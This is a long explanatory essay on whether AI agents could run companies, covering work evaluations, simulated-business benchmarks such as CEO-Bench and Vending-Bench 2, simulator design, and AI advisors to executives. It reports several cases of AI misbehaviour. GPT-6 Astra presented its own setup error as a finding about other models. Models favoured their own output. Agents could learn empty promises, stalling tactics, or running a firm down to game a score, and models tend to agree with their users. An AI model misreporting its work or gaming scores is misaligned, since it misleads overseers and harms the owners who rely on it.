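Models did better at clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than at work that called for judgment. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. An executive who made the same mistake might conclude that nobody wanted a new product when the shops had never stocked it.

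Newer models narrowed the gap in November but didn't close it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings.

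Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but they were 17 points apart on this work. This is a problem for a developer relying on transfer, because benchmarks are the main evidence available before a model tries the job. Using models as judges where no automatic score exists may not solve the problem, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

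Scores like these go out of date quickly. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Whether agents stay tied to a fixed horizon

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, expects this kind of training to produce agents that are competent at tasks up to roughly the length they practiced and unreliable at longer ones. If so, an agent that had mastered month-long projects would still be unable to run a company for five years.

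Small experiments support this. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, that learned to complete four-step workflows perfectly but completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and none with sixteen steps. Training at the longer lengths brought high success at all three, so the model had failed from lack of practice, not because it was too small. Men and colleagues' short-task model failed in the same way. A developer can fix this for workflows by collecting longer examples, but can't do the same for corporate strategy.

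One reply is that these were small models with narrow training, and that large models with varied training may generalize further. Training on longer examples also seems to teach some skills that are useful on tasks of any length. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents that operate a computer by typed commands, after training on examples of different lengths. Agents trained on the shortest examples recovered from a failure in 61 of their successful attempts, and those trained on examples four times as long did so in 83. An agent that can recover from mistakes has less need to get every step right, so its chance of success should fall more slowly as tasks get longer. But the total number of successes leveled off, at 111 with the second-longest examples and 110 with the longest, possibly because the agents had learned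 to persist too long.

A five-year job also may not require a five-year horizon. Executives work through a series of meetings and decisions, so a company could run an agent on tasks that last a day or a week and pass its goals and notes from each task to the next. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, finds that agents increasingly rely on the software around them to organize their work and recover from errors.

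This works as long as each short task can be judged separately, which isn't true of some of the most important executive decisions. An agent that trims the research budget every quarter may do well on every quarterly task and leave the company with nothing to sell in year four. To discourage this, a developer would have to score the early quarters by their effect on year four, which brings back the long wait for results. *The Horizon Gap* describes a shift in training from a single score at the end toward scores for individual steps, but scoring the steps of a strategy would require a judge who can tell good steps from bad ones before the results arrive.

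The survey also finds that no theory yet predicts how performance declines as tasks get longer. If an agent succeeds at month-long tasks, a board therefore has some reason to be optimistic about year-long ones, but it can't calculate the probability of success.

### Whether agents can learn on the job

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raises a different objection. AI developers pay for custom training environments, where models practice particular kinds of work, such as using a web browser or building a spreadsheet. Patel takes this demand as a sign that models cannot learn on the job. A company doesn't build a replica of its accounts department for a new accountant to practice in, because the accountant can learn its systems in a few weeks. If models could do the same, developers would have much less reason to pay for these environments.

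Surge AI's experiment suggests that developers may also pay for environments to improve a model's general skill, if training on 363 office tasks can make it better at coding. Some of the demand may also be economic. When thousands of customers want the same work done, training a model once costs less than having every copy learn separately, even if each copy could. Neither reason applies well to executive work. The gains in Surge AI's experiment were largest on the kind of task the model had practiced, and what a chief executive learns about one company's staff, customers and board is of little use to an agent at another company. A model that cannot learn on the job would therefore be at a particular disadvantage in this role.

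Recent models can learn a good deal within a single session. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says there that the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A new employee learns how an office works in much the same way. But a game responds to every move at once, and the player can experiment with little at stake. A new chief executive could learn something by closing a division as an experiment, but it would be very expensive.

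Byrnes's objection, that a model with fixed weights cannot keep acquiring new concepts, is about learning that lasts beyond a session. Researchers are developing several ways to store what an agent learns after deployment. *The Horizon Gap* sorts them by whether they use the text the model is currently working with, external storage such as notes, or the weights. It concludes that the longer a form of memory lasts, the less faithful it is, and that none of the three avoids this trade-off. For example, an agent might have the full transcript of this morning's board meeting in front of it, a page of notes on last year's meeting, and only a general tendency in its weights from the meeting the year before.

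Changing a model's weights can also damage what it already knows. Men and colleagues trained a model on lessons from several teacher models, each skilled in a different environment. When the teachers' ways of planning were compatible, the skill carried over to environments the model had not seen. When they partly overlapped, the model could learn a new way of planning without forgetting much of the old one. But when they conflicted completely, it lost much of its earlier ability. For the same reason, an agent that updated its weights while rescuing a failing retailer might become worse at running a growing one.

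In those experiments, a teacher supplied the lessons, but an executive agent would have to draw them from its own company's results. Those results arrive late and mostly reflect causes other than the agent's decisions, so it could easily learn the wrong lessons. And if its weights changed every month, by year three it would no longer be the agent the board had tested before appointing it, so the board would have to keep testing it for as long as it held the job.

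## Building simulated companies to train and test in

An agent that practices in a simulated company can make its beginner's mistakes without anyone losing a job. But somebody first has to specify how customers, suppliers and rivals respond, and the agent will learn those responses whether or not real people behave that way.

Most simulated companies are tests for existing models, but they are still informative about training because they show what designers include and leave out, and which strategies score well.

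### How a simulated startup works

In CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues at Princeton put the agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. The company starts with $1 million in cash and no customers, and the agent's score is the cash left after 500 days. If cash falls below zero, the run ends. The agent works one simulated week at a time and writes short programs that call 34 tools, which set prices, buy advertising, fund research, add computing capacity and negotiate with large customers. A database of 19 tables holds records such as payments, cancellations and support requests. Before each week, the agent loses its history except for a memory file that it maintains.

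Customers fall into 26 groups with different budgets, standards and responses to advertising. The agent can't see these preferences and has to infer them from sales, cancellations and posts on a simulated social network. It has to pay for market research before it can sell to some of the groups.

Each customer has a maximum price and demands more quality as the price rises. In simplified form, a customer's surplus is

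s = Q − R(C)

where Q is the quality the customer experiences and R(C) is the quality they demand at price C. The customer subscribes only if the price is within budget and s is not negative. If several plans qualify, the customer picks the one with the largest surplus. Q depends on the product itself, but slow service, unanswered support requests and advertisements inside the product all lower it.

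The delay comes from memory. A customer's satisfaction M on day t mixes the previous day's satisfaction with the day's surplus:

M(t) = λM(t − 1) + (1 − λ)s(t)

Suppose λ is 0.9, zero is neutral, and a customer's surplus has been steady at 10 until the agent cuts its support budget and the surplus drops to −5. Satisfaction is still about 2 after a week and turns negative only on the eleventh day. Customers decide whether to cancel on billing days, which are 30 days apart, so at the agent's next weekly review the cut has saved money and done little visible damage. Over the following weeks, unhappy customers cancel and the company's reputation falls among similar customers. The same advertising budget then brings in fewer new customers.

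From time to time a competitor improves its product, and customers then demand more quality at every price. The competitor can also copy between 20% and 50% of the agent's general improvements, but it catches up more slowly with improvements aimed at one customer group.

In CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues reduced the product to a quality score because they had found no reliable way to judge a model's ideas for changing it. An agent therefore can't succeed the way Byrnes's imagined founder would, by thinking of a business that nobody has tried. They also left out fundraising, security and legal compliance. The agent has no staff to hire or win over, since it just spends money on development and support.

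### Fixed rules and role-playing models

Formulas like these determine almost everything that happens to NovaMind. A designer could instead ask a language model to play each customer or supplier. The agent could then negotiate in ordinary language, as an executive does, but the role-playing model may be too easy to persuade. Chen and colleagues criticize the vending-machine simulation Vending-Bench because a supplier played by a language model can reward an agent's unrealistic promises. For example, an agent might promise to order 10,000 cans a month for years, get a discount on its first 100, and never order again. If the simulated supplier doesn't remember the broken promise, an agent trained this way would learn to make empty promises.

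*Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' later version of that simulation, has tougher suppliers, which may quote an unreasonable price or try a bait-and-switch. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs based these changes on its experience with real vending machines. These changes guard against an agent that trusts everyone, but a supplier that drives a hard bargain can still believe an agent's false promise.

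Fixed rules also have weaknesses. In CEO-Bench, a large customer that rejects the agent's price makes a counteroffer, and each later counteroffer is closer to the customer's limit, the most it would pay. For example, if the limit is $100, the first counteroffer is $60 and the gap halves each round, the customer offers $60, $80, $90 and so on until it stops replying. An agent could learn to stall for the right number of rounds, which would be a poor way to treat a real buyer who has another supplier available.

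A designer could combine the two methods by letting a language model write the supplier's emails while a fixed program determines what the supplier accepts, based only on orders the agent has paid for. CEO-Bench does something similar with social media. Its simulator scores each customer group's reaction to the agent's posts from −1 to 1, but limits how much that score can change the number of new customers, so even a very well-written post can't make up for a bad product.

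### How well models run these companies

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each and ranked them by their best run. In the July 2026 version, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Nine other models survived at least one run but always ended with less than they started with, and the remaining four went bankrupt in every run.

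A simple program that doesn't use a language model finished with $15.8 million. It kept its prices fixed for all 500 days and served a single customer group. It spent $6,000 a day on improvements for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising.

The program had two advantages over the models. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on the same random seed (the number that fixes a simulation's chance events) used in the models' runs, and reported the best. They also let it look up the best advertising channel for its customers, which the models had to work out from sales data. The result shows that a simple strategy worth $15.8 million existed in this simulated market, but not that the program would beat the models in an unfamiliar one.

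Ranking models by their best run also overstates their typical performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190, so its average was about $3.8 million. With so few runs, rankings can also change. Chen and colleagues listed GPT-5.5 among the leading models on their project page in June, but in the July version its best completed run ended with $33,260.

The software around a model also affects its performance. Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, than in the Princeton team's minimal software, and Sol did worse in OpenAI's equivalent, Codex. Both took far fewer steps per simulated day in the coding tools. *FromPitch2Board* (2026), a football management test, separates these effects by combining models with different software and varying how much of the club the agent runs.

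CEO Arena tests the rule-based program differently. Yan and colleagues ran 27 markets, each with eight competing companies that started with $500,000 apiece. GPT-6 Astra made an average profit of about $117,000, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. The program came fourth, with an average loss of $47,000, ahead of five other models. Two-thirds of all the companies ended up worth less than when they started.

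The program fell from first place in CEO-Bench to fourth in CEO Arena. Better models explain only part of the drop, because the same model, Sol, lost to the program in CEO-Bench and beat it in CEO Arena. Yan and colleagues chose their program in a separate search over 75 simulated worlds, so it had less chance to fit the test. It also competed against rivals that changed their prices in response to its own.

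Vending-Bench 2 simulates a smaller business. An agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine in San Francisco for a year, finding suppliers on the internet and ordering from them by email. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The table gives the average bank balance over five runs, taken from the leaderboard when GPT-6 Astra was its newest entry.

| Rank | Model | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
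| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| 5 | Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |
| 6 | GLM-5.2 | $8,314 |
| 7 | GLM-5.3 | $8,164 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| 9 | GPT-5.5 | $7,524 |
| 10 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 |

Andon Labs finds that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. The record has risen by about $822 a month.

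Some models do well on one leaderboard and badly on the other. Claude Opus 4.7 ranks third on Vending-Bench 2, but it lost 93% of NovaMind's money in its best CEO-Bench run. Claude Fable 5 led CEO-Bench but averaged only about $5,700 on Vending-Bench 2. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because a vending business grows steadily once the agent has found good products and suppliers, while NovaMind has to spend heavily for months before it earns much. In Fable 5's best run, NovaMind was down to about $626,000 by day 30. A company choosing an agent would need to know which of these two businesses its own resembles.

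Two unrelated tests have almost the same name as Princeton's. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) also call their benchmark CEO-Bench, but it doesn't simulate a running company. A model reads 13 scenarios in which finance, technology, operations and marketing chiefs give conflicting advice, and it decides how much capital to move between business units. All five models scored highest on obeying the constraints and lowest on matching the size of the move to the company's situation. Turing's *Introducing CEO Bench* describes more than 500 office tasks based on the files of an invented company, Cirrus Sleep, which contain some intentionally inconsistent figures.

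### Why comparisons with people disagree

Professionals easily beat AI models in one simulated company, while amateurs mostly lost to them in another. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) built EnterpriseArena, in which the agent is the finance chief of a consumer lender for 132 months. Each month it can close the books to get accurate accounts, try to raise money, or do nothing. It starts with $15 million and scores zero if the cash runs out.

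Only 16% of the models' runs lasted all 132 months. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of its months and never survived. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, survived four out of five runs and averaged $78.8 million. Two finance professionals, with more than 8 and 14 years of experience, both survived and averaged $152.2 million. They closed the books in 94% of months. They seldom tried to raise money, but three-quarters of their attempts succeeded, compared with about a quarter of Qwen3.5-9B's.

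The reported averages and spreads imply that the two professionals played quite differently. One raised about $304 million, half of it in loans, and the other raised about $110 million and borrowed nothing. Their scores work out to roughly $173 million and $131 million, both far above the best model's average.

That gap may partly reflect the human experts' familiarity with the simulator. Two experts with exactly the same lengths of experience as those tested had checked its accounts while Han and colleagues were building it, and they may well have been the same people. The models tested were also weaker than the best of late 2026. Qwen3.5-9B survived four runs, while a related model over 40 times its size survived one, but this is too little evidence to conclude that small models suit this work better. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear about a fifth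 of the time.

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models run a football club for 20 simulated years, trading players, negotiating contracts, building facilities and answering to a board that could fire the manager. Claude Fable 5 averaged 90.9 points over three runs. A program that could see the players' hidden abilities averaged 95.5, and a hand-written program that could not see them averaged 17.1, below every model.

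Six people who had never played FM-Bench also tried it. The board fired four of them for good, after several second chances. The other two scored 74.6 and 60.0, and the better score would have ranked 13th alongside the 15 models. The person who earned it spent ten hours on the run, while the four who were fired spent between 1.5 and 5 hours.

| | EnterpriseArena | FM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| People | Two finance professionals | Six first-time players |
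| Choices | One of three actions a month | 26 tools at 340 to 400 decision points |
| Best person or average | $152.2 million (average) | 74.6 points (best) |
| Best model's average | $78.8 million | 90.9 points |

These results are compatible because the professionals had a few familiar choices in their own field, while the football players had hundreds of choices in a game they were still learning. Neither study compared experienced chief executives with current models after both had time to practice. A board needs that comparison, and it would be fairly cheap to run.

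Wang and colleagues did find some differences in how people and models work. The human players made standing rules, such as signing every contract for the maximum length, and changed policies that were failing. The models were poor at learning prices. When a club rejects a bid in FM-Bench, the club's hidden asking price goes up, and the typical model made 30 offers for every player it signed, even after years of rejections. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in its notes that it should spend idle cash on good players, but in a version of the league where models competed against each other, it finished with about 2.1 billion credits unspent. More practice might fix such habits, which is one reason to train in simulated companies as well as test in them.

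### Training in simulated worlds

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes training of this kind. Its simulator, SMB Bench, contains six businesses. The researchers train an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on material from four of them, use the fifth to develop the method, and hold back the sixth for a single test at the end.

During training, the simulator replays a business up to a chosen morning between day 60 and day 85, and the agent then continues from there four times. The four continuations share the same past and the same future luck, so they differ only because of what the agent does from that morning on.

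Simulating two decisions from the same starting point with the same luck greatly reduces the noise that makes real company results hard to learn from. If the two results have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, sharing the luck multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 1 − ρ. With a correlation of 0.9, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 157 pairs instead of 1,570 results per group. The developer still needs to test from many starting points, because a decision that works in one possible future may fail in another.

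A simulator removes the wait for results, but each attempt is still expensive. Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench cost $265 at public prices. At that rate, 10,000 practice runs would cost about $2.7 million, and 100 million runs, the number of attempts in Reflection's reinforcement learning run, would cost about $27 billion. A developer training its own model would pay less, but a 500-day run would still use far more computing power than an ordinary coding task. Continuing from day 60 instead of starting over saves much of the cost.

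Stopping simulations early would be risky because training could then reward strategies that do well at first but poorly by the end. In one FM-Bench world, the models' ranking after five years had a correlation of only 0.19 with the final ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished 12th.

Other researchers have tried to avoid building a simulator by hand. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), from Meta and Ohio State University, starts with an expert's recorded actions and has the agent try alternatives at the same points. The agent learns from the results, without a reward. This lets the agent learn more from a few demonstrations, but it still needs an environment that responds to the alternatives, which a real company can't offer.

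DreamGym, another 2025 project involving Meta researchers, replaces the environment with a language model that generates both the response to each action and the reward. In the experiments, agents that first trained in this generated world then needed less practice in the real environment. The experiments covered websites, online shopping and text-based household tasks, where the real environment was available to finish the training and check the result.

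A language model could generate a company in the same way. Its training data describes thousands of price wars, so it could write a plausible response from a rival. Practicing against these responses might help an agent apply business knowledge that it already has but seldom uses, such as Opus 4.8's advice to itself about idle cash. The agent couldn't learn how one particular rival behaves unless someone supplied that information. The simulation would also reproduce common errors. If business books exaggerate the benefits of bold acquisitions, the simulated results will exaggerate them too.

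Forecasting is one way to bring in real information. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) trains agents to forecast as well as act, on household, science, shopping, customer-service and phone-app tasks. Forecasting ability seems relevant to running a company, because Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 predicted NovaMind's cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than three of the weaker models. A real company could check an agent's sales forecasts every month without letting it make any decisions. However, an agent that predicts next month's sales well can still be wrong about how a price cut would change them.

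A better score in a simulated company may not lead to better results in a real one. Yan and colleagues write that nobody has tested whether performance in CEO Arena carries over to real firms. Han and colleagues warn that developers might overfit to EnterpriseArena's rules, and that readers might mistake a high score for readiness to manage real money. The sealed business in SMB Bench guards against memorizing the training businesses, but the same people designed all six businesses, so the agent could still learn the designers' mistaken assumptions.

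### Telling a useful simulator from a misleading one

A simulator needs to be more accurate for training than for testing, because training searches for whatever scores well. Suppose a developer compares 1,000 strategies that would all earn the same in reality, and the simulator's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10%. The best-scoring strategy will appear about 32% better than average, entirely because of error. Reinforcement learning searches through many more strategies, so it is likely to find any mistake in the simulator that an agent can exploit.

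A good check is to read the highest-scoring runs and ask whether a sensible owner would want a real company run that way. In CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol gained customers quickly, then lost them all by day 420. Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers earlier. Both still finished with more money than they started with. The score counts only cash on the last day, so revenue that a loyal customer would bring in after day 500 adds nothing. An agent trained on this score could learn to run companies down.

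EnterpriseArena's score has a different flaw. It adds five times the final year's revenue to the cash on hand and subtracts a small penalty for using tools, but it deducts nothing for the share of the company that new investors own. Cash made up about 90% of the professionals' average score, and the professionals had raised more than that amount from investors and lenders. An agent trained on this score would be rewarded for selling as many shares as it could, regardless of the effect on existing owners.

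FM-Bench avoids some of this by counting the value of the squad and facilities and by adding points for each season's honors. But the run still ends after 20 years, and the models that did best tended to cut back on youth training and building as the end approached. Wang and colleagues treat this as good planning, which it is when everyone knows the final date, but real companies rarely have one. A developer could hide the end date from the agent, or keep the simulation running for some years after the agent leaves and include those years in the agent's score.

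Changing the simulated world can reveal whether a strategy depends on one of that world's quirks. When Wang and colleagues replaced FM-Bench's scripted opponents with other models, Fable 5 stayed in first place but Kimi K2.6 fell from second to ninth. In the scripted league, each of the top four runs kept winning the title until the end. When models played each other, ten different models won the title, because rivals bid for the leader's best players. A company's competitors also react, so an agent that has practiced only against fixed opponents will tend to expect its early successes to last.

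A developer can train an agent on many versions of a market, with different customers, delays and rivals, so that only strategies that work in most of them score well. Robotics researchers use this method to prepare robots for conditions that no simulator reproduces exactly. It helps only if the real market falls within the range of versions. If every version leaves out staff, as both CEO-Bench and CEO Arena do, the agent won't learn that its best engineers might resign after a round of cuts.

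The simulator's rules also need checking against real data. Yan and colleagues cite published estimates of how strongly sales respond to prices and advertising. Han and colleagues base EnterpriseArena's economic conditions on historical figures, and their experts checked that its accounts were consistent. But accounts can be consistent even if the simulated company's borrowers behave unlike real ones. A more convincing test would be to start the simulator from a real company's past position, enter the decisions its executives made, and compare the simulated results with what followed. Even then, the test would cover only the decisions those executives made.

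The most direct way to check a simulator is to have it predict something before it happens. A retailer could have its simulator forecast the effect of a price change, make the change in 100 randomly chosen stores, and compare the forecast with actual sales. After a few dozen such trials, the retailer would know roughly how far to trust the simulator on prices, but almost nothing about how well it predicts the effects of rare events such as mergers.

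## Putting an AI advisor beside the executive first

An AI advisor can work in a real company before anyone trusts it to run one. It deals with the staff, customers and rivals that simulators leave out, and a person decides what to do with each recommendation. This stage gathers data for an autonomous successor, as Dearnaley proposed, and also brings the AI into discussions of plant closures, appointments and acquisitions. But executives will keep inviting it only if its advice is worth their time.

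### Whether advice helps

The most informative trial, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), involved 640 Kenyan small-business owners, including food sellers, farmers and car-wash operators. From May to November 2023, a random half could get advice over WhatsApp from OpenAI's GPT-4, which was instructed to act as a Kenyan business mentor. The others received an online training guide.

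On average, the advisor made almost no difference to sales and profits. But owners in the top half of performers before the trial did about 15% better with it than similar owners without it, while those in the bottom half did nearly 10% worse. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, is more cautious about the gain, saying that high performers "may have benefited".

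*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that stronger and weaker performers asked similar questions and received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. Weaker performers tended to follow generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise more, which raised their costs and shrank their margins. Stronger performers chose ideas that suited their business. One cybercafe owner rented out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

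Some simple arithmetic shows how the same advice can help one owner and hurt another. Suppose a share p of recommendations is good, each good one adds g to profit, and each bad one costs l. If an owner adopts a share a of the good ones and a share b of the bad ones, the average gain per recommendation is

V = p·a·g − (1 − p)·b·l

Suppose 40% of recommendations are good, and that adopting a good one gains $1,000 (g) while adopting a bad one loses $1,000 (l). An owner who adopts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones gains an average of $240 per recommendation, but one who adopts 90% of both loses $180. An AI that acted on all its own recommendations would lose $200. The same system can therefore be useful as an advisor and harmful as an executive. GPT-4 is long out of date, and better advice would protect careless users too. If 70% of recommendations were good, the owner who adopts 90%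 of everything would gain $360.

Advice seems more reliably useful when somebody has already defined the task. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, cite a 2023 trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Those who used GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of over 40% higher quality. The Kenyan owners, like executives, had to decide which problem to work on.

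In 2024 a Cambridge team including Hamza Mudassir compared GPT-4o with 344 people, among them college students and senior executives at a South Asian bank. Each played the chief executive of a car company in a game designed by the researchers' startup, Entrepreneur reported. Players tried to raise the company's market value without getting fired by a virtual board. GPT-4o did better than the people on profitability and market share but handled unpredictable disruptions badly, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. An executive who followed the model in ordinary times and overruled it in a crisis might have done better than either alone, but the researchers didn't test that combination.

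*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports an experiment in which executives did consult a model, though on a much narrower question. Nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, while others consulted ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their old ones. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate.

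The result on accuracy is weak evidence because everyone forecast the same stock, Nvidia, and the optimists would have looked accurate if its price had jumped. The choice of stock may also have encouraged optimism, because the researchers picked Nvidia for its large price rise, as Çelebi (2025) notes in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. The overconfidence is more worrying for an advisor stage, because an executive who feels surer after every consultation has less reason to ask anyone else.

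Founders may also fail to notice where AI could help them. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, ran a trial with 515 fast-growing startups and told some of them how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. The startups that were told this found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. The trial didn't test advice from AI, but it suggests that a company should show its executives worked examples instead of just giving them access to AI.

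There is less evidence about large strategic decisions. Harvard Business Review's *When AI Gets a Board Seat* (2025) describes an executive team, led by Markus Giesswein, that used ChatGPT in its own meetings. The executives had worked together for decades and knew they had shared blind spots. ChatGPT's long lists prompted them to consider more options, but they benefited more from having to slow down and break from their usual routine. This was most obvious when they debated closing their manufacturing facilities. This was one team with no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT improved the team's decisions.

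### How executives use AI now

Most executives use AI too little for it to learn much about their work. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than two-thirds used AI in a typical week, and chief executives were more likely to do so than finance chiefs, but average use was 1.5 hours a week. Zillman (2026), in *What Mark Zuckerberg’s AI sidekick could teach CEOs about leading by example*, reports that nearly 70% used it for less than an hour, including 28% who didn't use it at all, so a minority of heavier users must account for most of the total.

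Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, is the best-known of the enthusiasts. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that he was building an AI agent to help him do his job. The report, quoted in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent To Help Him Be CEO*, relied on one unnamed person familiar with the project. The agent was still in development but already retrieved answers that Zuckerberg would otherwise have had to get through layers of staff. Meta did not immediately respond to Zillman's questions about it. These accounts describe a tool for finding information rather than an advisor that recommends decisions.

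By September, Zuckerberg had been using the agent, according to Julio Ottino and Brian Uzzi in *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can usefully remove delays caused by scheduling, approvals and paperwork, but they worry that it will also remove disagreement. When a question passes through several people, one of them may challenge its premise or recall that the company tried the same thing three years ago. An agent that goes straight to the data skips those people. Ottino and Uzzi therefore want AI to look for contrary evidence and argue against the user. Their essay offers no measurements, but the Nvidia experiment is consistent with their concern, since the executives who talked to other people were the ones who became more cautious.

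A court case contains a more detailed record of an executive taking a strategic problem to a chatbot. The South Korean games company Krafton had bought Unknown Worlds, the studio that made *Subnautica*, and faced a $250 million earnout, an extra payment that depended on the studio's later results. Fortune (2026) reported that Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, consulted ChatGPT about how to avoid paying. Krafton then dismissed the studio's three key executives and took control of its operations. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery found that Krafton had broken the purchase agreement, as the lawyers Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger explain in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*. The court reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the earnout period by the length of his absence.

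Kim might have done the same without a chatbot, but the case shows that an advisor can make an executive better at pursuing a bad plan. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* also warns that an executive's prompts may not be legally privileged if they don't involve advice from a lawyer, so an opponent in court may be able to obtain them.

### Designing the advisor's role

A company setting up an advisor has to choose which decisions the advisor will cover. Frequent decisions with quick results, such as prices and advertising budgets, let the company check whether the advice helps. A retailer could show its managers the advice for a randomly chosen half of their pricing decisions. By the formula used earlier for company-years, about 63 independent decisions in each half would be enough to detect an improvement of half a standard deviation. No company makes enough acquisitions to run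 such a check, but the advisor should still cover them, because otherwise it learns nothing about how the executive judges them.

The advisor also needs enough information to avoid generic suggestions. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the Kenyan trial's researchers recommend giving an AI advisor the user's business data, finances and competitive position. They also suggest adding warnings about tactics that destroy margins and providing a human expert to consult when the stakes are high. In a large company, the advisor could receive the same papers as the executive and, if participants agree, meeting transcripts. After the Krafton ruling, the company's lawyers would probably want to decide which legal matters the executive may discuss with the advisor.

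The executive should write down a provisional decision and the main reason for it before reading the advice. Parra-Moyano and colleagues had collected forecasts beforehand, and only for that reason could they tell that ChatGPT had made forecasts worse. Without that first view, a company that sees the executive and the advisor agree can't tell whether the advisor changed the executive's mind. At five minutes each, 300 decisions a year would take 25 hours, so some executives will do this only for the larger ones. Writing a view down can make people stubborn about it, which is a reason to call it provisional and keep it private until the decision is final.

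The advisor should make its recommendation before it sees the executive's view, because models tend to agree with their users. The executive then reads the recommendation, decides, and gives a brief reason if they reject or change what the AI proposed. A later system could learn from those reasons.

### Whether an advisor could be enough

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman gave reasons why companies might gain little by replacing an advised executive with an autonomous AI. They imagined two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisors. Both firms can use AI for software, design and marketing, so the AI-run firm has an advantage only if AI is much better than people at long-term strategy.

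Barak and Edelman doubt that it would be. A detailed weather model easily beats a simple one over the next few days, but its advantage fades in longer forecasts. They expect the same of business strategy because it depends on many people whose reactions are hard to predict. They add that strategy is hard to train for because useful rewards become exponentially rarer as tasks get longer. Motwani and colleagues later found the same with chains of arithmetic.

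Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army entrance tests as evidence that raw mental ability matters less in long-range work. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. A commenter replied that executives also rely on experience, that companies choose them imperfectly, and that their high pay suggests their ability affects results. The scores are also weak evidence about an AI far outside the human range, because they compare only people who already hold these jobs.

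Chess is a less comforting precedent, which Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote. Teams of a person and a chess program used to beat programs playing alone, but the programs became so strong that the person presumably added nothing. Business is much less predictable than chess, so people may remain useful for longer there. The success of the fixed-price program in CEO-Bench gives this view some support, but the support would be stronger if such a program had done as well in CEO Arena.

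The argument is weaker on cost and speed. A board might replace a human chief executive with an AI no better at strategy if the AI was much cheaper or could decide in minutes at any hour. Barak and Edelman also want the advisor to explain how each decision would improve something measurable. For example, it might propose selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The executive can check within months whether market share rose, but must still judge whether the gain is worth the losses in the long term. If the Kenyan results apply to larger firms, some executives will make that judgment well and others badly, so a firm with a human chief executive could compete only if it had chosen a good one.

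If Barak and Edelman are right, the shortage of data for training AI executives matters less, because companies could get most of the benefit of AI from systems that don't need that data. They could stop at the advisor stage and keep improving the advisor.

### What a private advisor does to the boardroom

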